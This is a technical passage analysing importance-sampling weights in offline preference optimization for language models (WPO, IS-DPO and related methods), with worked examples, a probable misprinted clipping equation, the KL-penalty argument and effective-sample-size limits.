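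The likelihood weights do worse if some styles can be worded in more ways than others. Suppose C is the longest style and has ten million wordings, so each is a tenth as probable. The shares become 89%, 7% and 3%. BC now counts for less than it did without any weights, although the current policy would produce it more often than either other pair. The extra wordings don't affect the ratio weights.

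Length normalization prevents this distortion, but it also removes nearly all of the correction. For responses of 200 tokens, raising each probability to the power 1/200 brings the three pair weights to within 1% of one another, so the shares stay at 61%, 30% and 9%. The normalized weights of real pairs vary far more, but they mostly measure how predictable each token is under the policy, rather than how much more often the current policy would generate a response than the data policy did.

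Long text therefore behaves like the sampled dataset, and Ackermann and colleagues are right if the goal is an average over everything the current policy would write. WPO's weight before normalization is exact for a narrower goal, an average over the pairs already in the file, with each pair counted in proportion to how likely the current policy is to generate it. The weight does not correct for the data policy's influence on which pairs are in the file.

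The choice also affects how much each prompt counts. For any prompt, the average of the ratio for a single response, over samples from the data policy, is

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}=1$$

If the two responses are drawn independently, the weight for a pair also averages one, so all prompts keep the same influence on average. The raw likelihood weight for a single response averages $\sum_y\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is smaller for prompts that allow many different answers. This difference matters more when a dataset has only one pair per prompt, because weights can then only shift influence between prompts, not change the mix of responses within a prompt.

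### IS-DPO

Nguyen and colleagues build the ratio into DPO itself. Their method, Importance Sampling DPO (IS-DPO), minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IS-DPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y_w,y_l\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\,\log\big(1+e^{-\Delta_\theta}\big)\right]$$

They apply the same weight to IPO. They use the probabilities of whole responses, without length normalization, and substitute the reference policy for the data policy.

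The weight takes almost no extra computation, since both ratios already appear in the DPO loss. Each ratio equals $e^{\hat r_\theta/\beta}$, where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward of the response. The pair's weight is therefore $e^{(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)+\hat r_\theta(x,y_l))/\beta}$, which depends on the sum of the two implicit rewards rather than their difference, as the DPO loss does. At the first step, the current policy equals the reference policy and every pair has a weight of one, so IS-DPO starts as ordinary DPO. If training then lowers the log-probability of each response by 5, the pair's weight falls to $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005.

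Nguyen and colleagues prove that this objective is an unbiased estimate of the loss of online DPO, which samples both responses from the current policy during training. The proof applies the importance-weighting identity to pairs of responses. They also use the weight to argue that IS-DPO restores a KL penalty that offline DPO loses as the policy changes.

An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many possible datasets, but developers train on only one, and the theorem doesn't limit how far off the estimate from that one can be. In the three-response example, about one in six datasets of 20 pairs contains no BC comparison, though that pair should account for almost half of the weighted data. The other datasets make up for this by giving BC too much weight on average.

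As with WPO, the gradient depends on whether the software treats the weight as a constant. The printed objective has no stop-gradient operator, but the proof about the KL penalty treats the weight as a *detached weight*, keeping it outside the gradient. Without detachment, the gradient would gain the same kind of extra term as in WPO. At the first step, with $\beta=0.05$, the value Nguyen and colleagues use for dialogue, that term would lower the log-probability of the preferred response about 28 times as strongly as the DPO term raises it.

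With unlimited data from the reference policy, these extra terms would cancel at the first step, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one and so can't all fall. On a finite dataset they don't cancel. Every pair lowers the probability of its own responses, and there are no pairs containing the missing responses to counteract this. Detaching the weight avoids the problem by removing the extra terms.

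### A cap that the equation prints as a floor

Ratios of whole-response probabilities can become very large, and a few pairs can dominate the gradient as a result. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound for weighted reward models that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. IS-DPO truncates the weights, replacing any ratio above a threshold $\epsilon$ with $\epsilon$. This lowers variance but introduces some bias.

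The equation for this step, however, prints the weight as the *maximum* of the ratio and $\epsilon$. Read literally, it sets a floor, which would raise small weights and leave large ones unlimited. The abstract describes clipping the ratio to a maximum value, which calls for

$$w=\min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\;\epsilon\right)$$

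The reported experiments are also consistent with $\epsilon$ being a cap, not a floor. Nguyen and colleagues varied $\epsilon$ in a summarization task and got the highest win rate, about 92% according to a gold reward model, at $\log\epsilon=1$, or $\epsilon\approx2.72$. They write that larger thresholds allowed larger updates, but that a threshold that is too large lets a handful of samples dominate. A floor would not prevent that. All the ratios equal one at the first step, so a floor of 2.72 would give every pair the same weight. The paper reports that the ratios fall on average during training, so most pairs would stay at the floor and IS-DPO would hardly differ from DPO with a rescaled loss. Nguyen and colleagues, however, report clear differences between the two.

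The "max" is therefore almost certainly a misprint, but someone could easily copy it into a new implementation. The equations alone don't establish whether the method uses a cap or a stop-gradient operation, so anyone using the released code would need to check it for both.

A cap of 2.72 is strict for long text because it applies once the combined log-probability of the two responses has risen by 1. For two responses of 100 tokens each, an average increase of 0.5% in each token's probability is enough. All pairs above the cap get the same weight, but those that become less likely can still lose almost all of their weight. In the three-response example, the cap reduces BC's weight from 7.5 to 2.72, and the shares become 28%, 47% and 25%. BC's share is still much higher than its original 9%, but AC, whose weight is below the cap, ends up well above its on-policy share of 32%.

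### When the denominator is unknown

A ratio weight requires the data policy's probability for every response in the dataset, which Ackermann and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. They met this requirement in their own experiments by sampling the 278,496 training pairs from their fine-tuned models. They used a temperature of 1.0, which samples from a model's probabilities without rescaling them.

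Other sampling settings change the denominator even when the developer owns the model. For part of their work, Zhou and colleagues sampled new responses at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens likelier, and with top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% probability. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The lower temperature raises the first to about 0.96, and top-p sampling then discards the second, so the first is always chosen. Over 100 such positions, the sequence of likely tokens is about 38,000 times as probable as the model's unmodified probabilities imply. Responses that contain a discarded token never enter the data, and weighting the data can't make up for their absence.

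Zhou and colleagues chose each preference pair from those samples and one further response by a GPT-4 model. They kept a highly scored response as the preferred one and a lower-scored response as the dispreferred one, and they dropped prompts that had no such pair. A response's chance of entering the dataset therefore depended on its score as well as on the model that wrote it, so the exact denominator would also have to include that chance.

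With public datasets such as UltraFeedback, the problem is more basic, because the source models' probabilities are unavailable. A developer can then leave out the denominator, as in WPO, or use a substitute, as IS-DPO does with the reference policy. Splitting the exact ratio in two shows what this substitution leaves out:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}$$

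The first factor measures how far training has moved the policy, and the second measures the gap that existed before training. IS-DPO includes only the first. If the reference policy wrote the data, the second equals one, so omitting it changes nothing. With UltraFeedback, it can be very far from one. IS-DPO gives a GPT-4 answer that the small reference model would almost never write the same initial weight as an answer typical of that model. WPO would usually give the GPT-4 answer a lower weight from the start, if its wording is unlikely under the small model. The two methods respond to different gaps, and neither weight is exact on this dataset.

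The substitute can still be useful. Suppose the reference policy in the three-response example gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, while the data and current policies stay as before. Uncapped IS-DPO weights change the shares of the sampled pairs from 61%, 30% and 9% to 30%, 49% and 21%. The correction is partial, and its quality depends on how closely the reference policy resembles the data policy.

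Nguyen and colleagues tested IS-DPO on UltraFeedback and on Anthropic's dialogue data. Neither dataset came from their reference model, a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. For the dialogue data, they first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses, but this does less to match the source of the dispreferred responses, whose probabilities also appear in the denominator. The theorem on unbiasedness doesn't apply to either dataset, so it can't by itself explain gains there.

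A developer could instead train a separate model on all the responses in a dataset and use it to estimate the data policy's probabilities. But errors in the estimate multiply across tokens. If the estimate is 1% too low for every token, the ratio for a 200-token response is too large by a factor of about 7, and the weight of a pair of such responses is too large by a factor of more than 50. If all responses had the same length and the same error per token, this would only rescale the loss, but errors that differ between responses would distort the weights.

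### Other methods based on importance sampling

*SIPO* (2025) also uses ratio weights, but in preference optimization for diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise over many timesteps. It computes and clips a separate importance weight for each timestep. This avoids the product over the whole generation that produces extreme ratios in IS-DPO. A simpler variant in the same paper uses clipped weights only to suppress updates from unreliable timesteps. That stabilizes training but doesn't correct for the mismatch between old data and the current model, so the full method adds reweighting.

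An earlier method, Maximum Preference Optimization, uses importance sampling to derive a new loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) treats the preference itself as a reward, estimates the gradient of the expected reward from a fixed dataset, and adds a separate KL term to constrain the policy. Because the method doesn't correct the frequencies of pairs in the DPO loss, its results wouldn't show whether ratio weights improve DPO.

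Like IS-DPO, *TIS-DPO* is named for importance sampling, but it corrects for a different problem. It points out that DPO treats a response as a single unit, although some tokens affect the response's quality more than others. In the ideal dataset for DPO, it argues, every token within a preferred response would have the same expected reward, and likewise within a dispreferred one. No such dataset exists, so the method treats the real data as samples from a different distribution and weights individual tokens to imitate the ideal one.

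Those weights depend on each token's reward, which the method estimates by comparing the token's probability under two contrasting language models. For example, one model can be trained on preferred responses and the other on dispreferred responses. Suppose annotators reject an otherwise sound answer because it contains one wrong date. Ideally, the method would give the date's tokens a different weight from the rest of the answer, whereas IS-DPO multiplies the whole pair's loss by a single number. Token weights can therefore direct learning to the tokens that decided a preference. But they compare two auxiliary models, not the current policy with the data policy, so they don't measure whether the current policy would still write the response.

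## What the weights change in the learned reward

Likelihood weights and ratio weights both change how much each preference pair counts in the DPO loss, but they don't always change the implicit reward that minimizes it. With unlimited labels and a model flexible enough to express the annotators' reward, every set of positive weights gives the same implicit reward. Weights can change the learned reward when one of those conditions fails or when training stops before reaching the minimum, and both are normal for language models.

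### When every weighting gives the same reward

Suppose annotators prefer one response to another with probability $p$, and the implicit reward predicts a probability of $q_\theta$. Averaged over many labels, the DPO loss of that pair is $H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta)$. The entropy $H(p)$ reflects how inconsistent the labels are and doesn't depend on the model. If each pair occurs $n$ times and has weight $w$, the total loss is

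$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n\,w\,\big[H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta)\big]$$

Each divergence is at least zero and equals zero only when $q_\theta=p$. If one setting of the parameters reproduces all the probabilities, it minimizes every term, and therefore the sum, whatever the weights.

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove the unweighted version of this result. They describe DPO as a projection of the true reward onto the set of rewards the model can express, with the pair counts $n$ determining which errors matter most. Weighting replaces $n$ with $nw$. If the true reward is in the set, the projection does not change it.

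If responses A, B and C from the earlier example have true rewards of 0, 2 and 1, a model that can give each response its own reward will learn these values up to a shared constant. It will do so with either the data policy's pair shares of 61%, 30% and 9% or the on-policy shares of 19%, 32% and 48%. Two of the three pairs are enough, because the reward differences between A and B and between A and C determine the difference between B and C. In general, the comparisons only need to link every response to the others, directly or through other responses.

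The argument also requires that the weight not depend on which response the annotator prefers, because a weight that did would distort $p$. WPO and IS-DPO meet this condition because they multiply the two responses' weights.

The Bradley-Terry model must hold too, and it can fail when annotators disagree. Suppose half of them rate A, B and C at 0, 4 and 8, and the other half are indifferent. The log-odds that B is preferred to A are then 1.05, as are those for C over B. A single reward would imply log-odds of 2.10 for C over A, but the true value is 1.10. No reward fits all three pairs, however flexible the model, so the solution depends on how often each pair occurs, even with complete coverage and infinite data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a case in which raising one response's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of two others. On-policy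 weights would change the ranking in such cases, but would not necessarily bring it closer to the users' average reward.

IPO's squared loss depends on the pair frequencies even when the Bradley-Terry model is exact. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) notes that the reward IPO learns for a response is, up to a constant, the probability that the response beats a random one from the data policy. In the example, B's probability of winning exceeds C's by 0.17 when the opponents come from the data policy and by 0.21 when they come from the current policy. Ratio weights would therefore change the reward IPO learns even with a fully flexible model and unlimited labels.

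### When the model cannot express the true reward

When the model can't fit human preferences exactly, its best fit to the old pairs generally differs from its best fit to the current policy's pairs, however much old data there is. The change in pairs is called *covariate shift*, which means that the inputs (here, the responses) change but annotators judge any given input the same way. Ackermann and colleagues interpret overoptimization as covariate shift combined with a misspecified model, a problem they trace to Shimodaira's 2000 work. Ratio weights make the fit converge to the best one for the current policy's pairs. Ackermann and colleagues add that this removes one source of error but doesn't guarantee that RLHF reaches the optimal policy.

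A one-parameter reward makes the effect easy to calculate. Keep the true rewards at 0, 2 and 1, but let the model express only rewards of $0$, $\theta$ and $2\theta$ for A, B and C. It can't rank B first, because B always lies halfway between the other two. For now, keep the current policy frozen at probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the weights don't change during the fit. Setting the derivative of the weighted loss to zero gives these results:

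| Weights | $\theta$ | B preferred to A (true: 88%) | C preferred to A (true: 73%) | B preferred to C (true: 73%) | Average loss on on-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 70% | 85% | 30% | 0.76 |
| Likelihood | 0.64 | 66% | 78% | 34% | 0.72 |
| Ratio | 0.23 | 56% | 61% | 44% | 0.68 |

Ratio weights lower the average loss on the pairs that the current policy produces, as expected from the theory. The error on BC, the most common of those pairs, shrinks from 43 percentage points to 29. But the model still ranks C above B, and its error on AB grows from 18 points to 32. The weighted fit is only slightly better than a reward that treats all responses as equal, which would have a loss of 0.69. It improves on the unweighted fit mainly by being less confident. The true reward would have a loss of 0.54, which this model cannot reach with any weighting.

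Weights can have a larger effect when the model can rank the best response first. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses, here called P, Q and R, whose true rewards are equivalent to 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy is uniform, and the model's single parameter gives implicit rewards of $\alpha$, $-\alpha$ and 0. If nearly all the comparisons are between P and R, training moves $\alpha$ towards 1. Q, the best response, then becomes less likely than it was before training, and the average true reward falls. If all three pairs are equally common, $\alpha$ is about $-0.43$ and the model ranks Q first.

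The ranking of P and Q reverses once comparisons of P with R exceed about 65% of the data, assuming the other two pairs are equally common. Every response has a probability of one third under the reference policy, so poor coverage doesn't cause the reversal. Weights based on the true pair frequencies would correct the imbalance between pairs, but IS-DPO's weights would not do so at the first step, when they all equal one.

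Gopalan and colleagues' method, AuxDPO, leaves the data unweighted and adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset, which lets the model fit labels that its own reward can't express. A constraint limits the offsets to reward changes that would leave the RLHF solution the same, at least for small policy changes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and measured how often it correctly ranked pairs from another dataset, RewardBench 2. AuxDPO raised accuracy by 32% relative to the starting model, compared with 14% for DPO. They also report that AuxDPO had a marked advantage when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, as expected if limited capacity causes the misfit. These results support their diagnosis but don't show which remedy is better, because they did not compare AuxDPO with weighting.

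### Large networks and the effect of training time

A large network may be able to order every training pair correctly, in which case it doesn't have to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights still matter in such networks. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the proportion of images the networks classified as dogs no longer clearly depended on them.

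The differently weighted networks also classified individual images similarly. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on a test image, where each weighting's answer was the majority vote of nine random seeds. Networks that differed only in their random seed agreed 78% of the time. The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to detect paraphrases. L2 regularization (a penalty on large parameters) and batch normalization restored part of the effect, but dropout didn't.

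The explanation comes from earlier theory on linear networks. If a model can order all its training examples correctly, the logistic loss has no finite minimum, because a larger gap always lowers it further. When the gap $\Delta$ is large, a pair's weighted loss is close to

$$w\,e^{-\Delta}=e^{-(\Delta-\log w)}$$

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the gap by $\log 256\approx5.5$. As the gaps grow, this fixed amount matters less, and the model approaches the boundary that has the widest margin between the examples, which does not depend on their weights.

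DPO has the same kind of loss, and most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the training labels can be separable. In a three-response example with perfectly consistent labels, Tang and colleagues found that DPO converged on the single best response even at $\beta=1$, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy. IPO's loss has a finite target for each gap, but if a network can meet every target exactly, the weights don't affect IPO's end point either.

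DPO runs usually stop long before the weights' effect could fade in this way. The gap is $\beta$ times a difference in log ratios, so offsetting a weight of 256 takes a difference of about 55 at $\beta=0.1$ and 555 at $\beta=0.01$. Developers typically make one to three passes through the data and may keep an early checkpoint to avoid overoptimization. The weights then affect the model that developers keep, even if they would have made no difference to a model trained to convergence.

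Byrd and Lipton's weights were also fixed, unlike those in WPO and IS-DPO. Suppose training has lowered the log-probability of a preferred response by 10 and that of the dispreferred response by 30. At $\beta=0.05$, the gap is only 1, but the uncapped IS-DPO weight has fallen to $e^{-40}$. The weight has changed far faster than the gap, so the argument that a fixed weight's effect eventually becomes negligible doesn't apply. That argument fits WPO better, because length normalization keeps its weights in a narrower range.

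In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain Byrd and Lipton's observations theoretically, using the solutions that gradient descent tends to find and the theory of margins. They extend the analysis to weights that a model learns along with its other parameters, but detached weights differ because training doesn't optimize them directly. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), when training has a finite number of steps, the effect of weights on generalization depends on how they change the margin and how well they balance the old and new distributions. Weights can therefore help even a network that fits all its training data, but the importance-weighting identity alone doesn't establish that they will.

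### A target that moves with the fit

In ordinary covariate shift, the new distribution doesn't depend on the model. Ackermann and colleagues come close to this setting because they hold each weighted reward model fixed while they update the policy many times. In DPO, every change in the implicit reward also changes the policy and therefore the weights, so the reward never has a fixed distribution to fit.

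The one-parameter example can include this feedback. Let both the data policy and the reference policy have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and set $\beta=1$. The unweighted fit, $\theta=0.86$, corresponds to a policy with probabilities of about 0.41, 0.27 and 0.32. Ratio weights for that policy give $\theta=0.48$ in the next fit. The resulting policy is closer to the reference policy, and its ratio weights give $\theta=0.64$. Further rounds settle at about $\theta=0.59$, where the reward best fits the pairs that its own policy would produce.

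With $\beta=0.25$, the policy reacts more strongly to the reward, so near the equilibrium each complete refit overshoots by more than the last and the values don't settle. Small gradient steps avoid this, which is a reason to update the weights and the model together rather than train to convergence between updates.

At $\beta=1$, the RLHF objective, which is the average true reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, rises from 0.63 for the unweighted fit to 0.65 at the equilibrium, about the most that this one-parameter family can achieve. The average true reward falls from 0.87 to 0.76, but the KL divergence falls by more, from 0.24 to 0.10. The weights make the policy move less in response to a partly wrong reward, but they still don't correct the order of B and C.

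If the model can express the true reward, the solution doesn't change when the weights depend on the policy being trained. The true reward minimizes the loss under every positive weighting, including the weighting given by its own policy.

### Restoring the KL penalty

Tang and colleagues developed a second explanation of the mismatch between old data and the current policy, which Nguyen and colleagues use to motivate IS-DPO. This explanation concerns the penalty that should keep the policy near the reference policy, rather than the accuracy of the reward.

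Let $g(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, and let $\rho=g(y_w)-g(y_l)$, so that the gap in the DPO loss is $\Delta_\theta=\beta\rho$. For small gaps, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\beta\rho}\big)\approx\log 2-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\rho+\frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\rho^2$$

The linear term favours the preferred response. The squared term penalizes any difference between the two log ratios, so it acts as a regularizer. The approximation is good well beyond the start of training if $\beta$ is small. Its error is only 0.005 at $\beta\rho=1$, which corresponds to a log-ratio difference of 100 when $\beta=0.01$.

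How the squared term affects the policy depends on where the responses come from. Write $s(y)$ for the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. If both responses are independent samples from the current policy, and the gradient doesn't flow through the sampling, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\tfrac12\rho^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(g_1-g_2)(s_1-s_2)\big]=2\,\mathbb{E}\big[g\,s\big]=2\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

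The cross terms vanish because $s$ averages to zero over a policy's own samples. The squared term therefore pulls the policy in the same direction as the KL penalty in RLHF when the data is on-policy.

Tang and colleagues print this equation without the factor of 2, and so do Nguyen and colleagues in their theorem about IS-DPO. But half the mean squared difference between two independent samples equals the variance, and *VarGrad* (2020), a paper on variational inference, contains a proof that the gradient of *half* the variance of the log ratio equals the KL gradient. The factor doesn't affect the direction, but it does affect the strength of the penalty. With the 2 included, and with small differences in reward, the on-policy DPO gradient is approximately

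$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big)$$

The expression in parentheses is the RLHF objective, with the intended coefficient of $\beta$ on the penalty. Without the factor of 2, the penalty would appear half as strong.

When the responses come from the reference policy instead, $s$ no longer averages zero, and a second term remains:

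$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\nabla_\theta\tfrac12\rho^2\big]=2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[g\,s\big]+2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[s\big]$$

Because training moves against the gradient, the second term lowers the probability of the sampled responses, and it grows as the policy moves away from the reference. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this shifts probability to responses outside the data. The first term can counteract the second. If the log-probability of every sampled response has fallen by 5, $\rho$ is zero for every pair, so the two terms cancel and the penalty has no effect.

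Tang and colleagues tested how closely the offline penalty tracks the KL divergence. In an example with mixtures of Gaussian distributions, the squared penalty had several local minima, some of them far from the reference policy, so reducing it could leave the policy stuck at a high KL divergence. In language models with 700 million parameters trained to summarize text, the squared penalty and the KL divergence rose together near the reference policy but became less closely related at low $\beta$, where the policy moved further away. Even where they rose together, the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 32 while the squared penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3. Controlling the offline penalty therefore controls the KL divergence only loosely.

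Ratio weights restore the on-policy average, including the correct gradient for the penalty, provided the data policy is the reference policy and the weights are detached. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a four-action problem. The actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 under the reference policy, and their rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. For values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1, they fit a policy to the optimal one and compared the gradient of the KL divergence with the gradient of the squared penalty using cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and $-1$ for opposite directions. Without weights, the similarity was high at large $\beta$, fell quickly as $\beta$ decreased and could become negative. With ratio weights, it stayed high throughout.

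The unweighted values are easy to reproduce at the exact optimal policy, assuming one adjustable parameter per action. The cosine similarity is 0.91 at $\beta=1$, 0.60 at $\beta=0.5$, 0.15 at $\beta=0.25$ and $-0.05$ at $\beta=0.05$. At $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy puts more than 99.9% of its probability on the action with reward 1. The KL penalty would move some of that probability back to the action with reward 0.5, which the reference policy favours. The unweighted penalty instead pushes both of these actions down and the two zero-reward actions up.

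The identity guarantees a cosine similarity of 1 at every $\beta$ when the ratio weights are exact. The test confirms the algebra in a case where every action is available, but it doesn't establish how well the method works with a few thousand sampled responses, where the weights vary widely and most possible responses are missing.

The restored penalty may also be too weak to explain IS-DPO's effect on training. Its coefficient is still $\beta$, so at $\beta=0.01$ a KL divergence of 30 subtracts only 0.3 from the reward. Yet Nguyen and colleagues report that IS-DPO stops at a divergence of about 30, which they compare to early stopping. The shrinking weights are a more likely cause. As the responses in a pair become less probable, the pair's whole gradient shrinks, including the part that would widen the gap between them.

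## How many pairs the weights leave in use

Exact ratio weights make the weighted loss correct on average, but they concentrate it on fewer pairs as the policy moves away from the data. Importance sampling always has this limit. In DPO, each gradient step is an average over weighted pairs, so a few very large weights make the step unreliable.

### Effective sample size

Suppose $n$ pairs have weights $w_i$, and their losses all have the same variance, whatever the weight. The weighted average then has the same variance as a plain average over

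$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

pairs. This number is the *effective sample size*. If nine pairs have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 9, it is 3.6. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the ratio weights leave 32% of the sampled pairs in use by this measure. The likelihood weights leave 89%, but they also correct much less of the mismatch.

Exact ratio weights have a mean of one, so in a large dataset the usable fraction of pairs is $1/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$. The quantity $\mathbb{E}[w^2]-1$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews results showing that importance sampling is accurate for bounded functions when the sample is much larger than $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$.

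A simple model links this fraction to the KL divergence. The log ratio of a long response is a sum of many token terms, so it is roughly normal if those terms don't depend too strongly on one another. Let $s$ be the variance of a pair's log weight over the data. Its mean must then be $-s/2$, because the weights average one, and

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2]=e^{2(-s/2)+4s/2}=e^{s},\qquad \frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}\approx e^{-s}$$

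The log weight has the same variance over pairs from the current policy, but its mean is $+s/2$, which is the KL divergence of the current policy's distribution over pairs from the data policy's.

The two responses in a pair are drawn independently, so both $s$ and the KL divergence are twice as large for a pair as for a single response. The usable fraction is therefore $e^{-4K}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence per response in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

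### What 60,000 pairs can support

At 0.5 nats per response, the weights leave about 8,100 effective pairs out of 60,000. The number falls to one at about 2.75 nats and is below one at 4 nats.

| KL per response | Effective pairs, variance formula | Effective pairs, KL formula | On-policy pairs with a weight above 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 8,100 | 22,000 | almost none |
| 1 nat | 1,100 | 8,100 | 0.0003% |
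| 2 nats | 20 | 1,100 | 0.7% |
| 4 nats | 0.007 | 20 | 23% |
| 30 nats | $5\times10^{-48}$ | $5\times10^{-22}$ | over 99.99% |

Small changes in token probabilities can add up to a divergence of four nats over a long response. Suppose a response consists of 200 choices between two tokens. The data policy picks the first token 50% of the time, and the current policy picks it 60% of the time. The divergence is 4.03 nats.

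The weights also reduce the data behind each update. At 0.5 nats, a batch of 64 pairs, the size Nguyen and colleagues use, has about nine effective pairs. When a dataset has one pair per prompt, losing pairs also means losing prompts. The effective sample size is even smaller when the policy changes unevenly across prompts. If the policy moves by 1 nat on half the prompts and not at all on the others, the average is still 0.5 nats, but the effective sample size falls from 8,100 to about 2,200.

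### The variance formula is too pessimistic

A sample can be large enough even when the variance formula suggests that it is far too small. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the required sample size is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence. The requirement can be higher or lower by a factor of about the exponential of the log weight's typical deviation from its mean.

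One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples compares two binomial distributions, the same calculation as for the 200 two-way choices above. For a pair of such responses, the number of pairs needed is about 6.5 million under the variance formula, while the exponential of the KL divergence is only about 3,100.

The variance is so high because of pairs too rare to appear in any dataset. At 4 nats per response, most of $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ comes from pairs with log weights near 24. These lie eight standard deviations above the mean, so fewer than one sampled pair in $10^{15}$ is that extreme. An effective sample size computed from the observed weights can therefore be too high, because it leaves out the heaviest pairs. For a related reason, Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using the observed variance to decide whether an estimate has converged.

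*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) offers another measure, the number of samples divided by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalized weights and uniform weights. Like the usual effective sample size, it lies between 1 and $n$ when computed from observed weights. The third column of the table gives its large-sample version, which leaves 20 pairs at 4 nats, compared with 0.007 under the usual measure.

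The 4-nat case is borderline by the criterion of Chatterjee and Diaconis, which requires about $e^8$, or 3,000, pairs. The 60,000 pairs here are 20 times as many, but the log weight has a standard deviation of 4, so a typical fluctuation changes a weight by a factor of 55, which exceeds that factor of 20. Their upper bound on the error is too loose to guarantee anything in this case.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) shows that an importance-sampling estimate converges if and only if the weight of a draw from the target distribution, divided by the sample size, tends to zero in probability. The paper studies the probabilities of rare events, but the same argument covers the average weight. For DPO, this means that pairs written by the current policy should rarely have weights anywhere near the number of pairs in the dataset.

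The last column of the table shows the results of this test. At 2 nats, fewer than 1% of the current policy's pairs have weights above 60,000. At 4 nats, 23% do, but a dataset of 60,000 pairs would contain only about 0.06 such pairs on average, so it would usually lack almost a quarter of what the weighted loss is meant to measure. The exact weights are therefore usable up to 1 or 2 nats per response, doubtful at 4 and useless far beyond that.

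Dividing by the sum of the weights doesn't remove the problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the normalized estimate needs about as large a sample as the unnormalized one.

### The divergence that IS-DPO reaches

In Nguyen and colleagues' summarization experiments, IS-DPO settled at a divergence of about 30 nats per response (a square root of about 5.5), which is far beyond this range. IS-DPO isn't computing the on-policy loss at that distance, because exact weights would need about $10^{26}$ pairs if the data came from the reference policy.

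The figure of 30 nats is somewhat uncertain. The paper's appendix estimates the divergence by averaging $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})+(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1)$ over responses sampled from the current policy. The unbiased version of this estimator has the inverse ratio, $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, in the second term. The printed version adds the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence, so it would greatly overstate the KL divergence. This is probably a misprint, but if the code did use the printed formula, a reading of 30 would correspond to only about 1.7 nats under the log-normal model, and exact weights would leave about 70 effective pairs out of 60,000.

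The average ratio falls during IS-DPO training, which suggests the same problem, since the ratio should average one over responses from the reference policy. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that when a sample is far too small, the average is usually below one because the sample is missing the few responses with very large ratios.

Even with a large sample, the average would fall if training lowered the probability of the responses used to compute it, or if those responses didn't come from the reference policy. A developer could rule out both causes by sampling fresh responses from the reference policy and tracking their average ratio. An average well below one would then show that the weights had stopped working, though an average near one would not prove that they were reliable.

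### An error bound that grows with the largest weight

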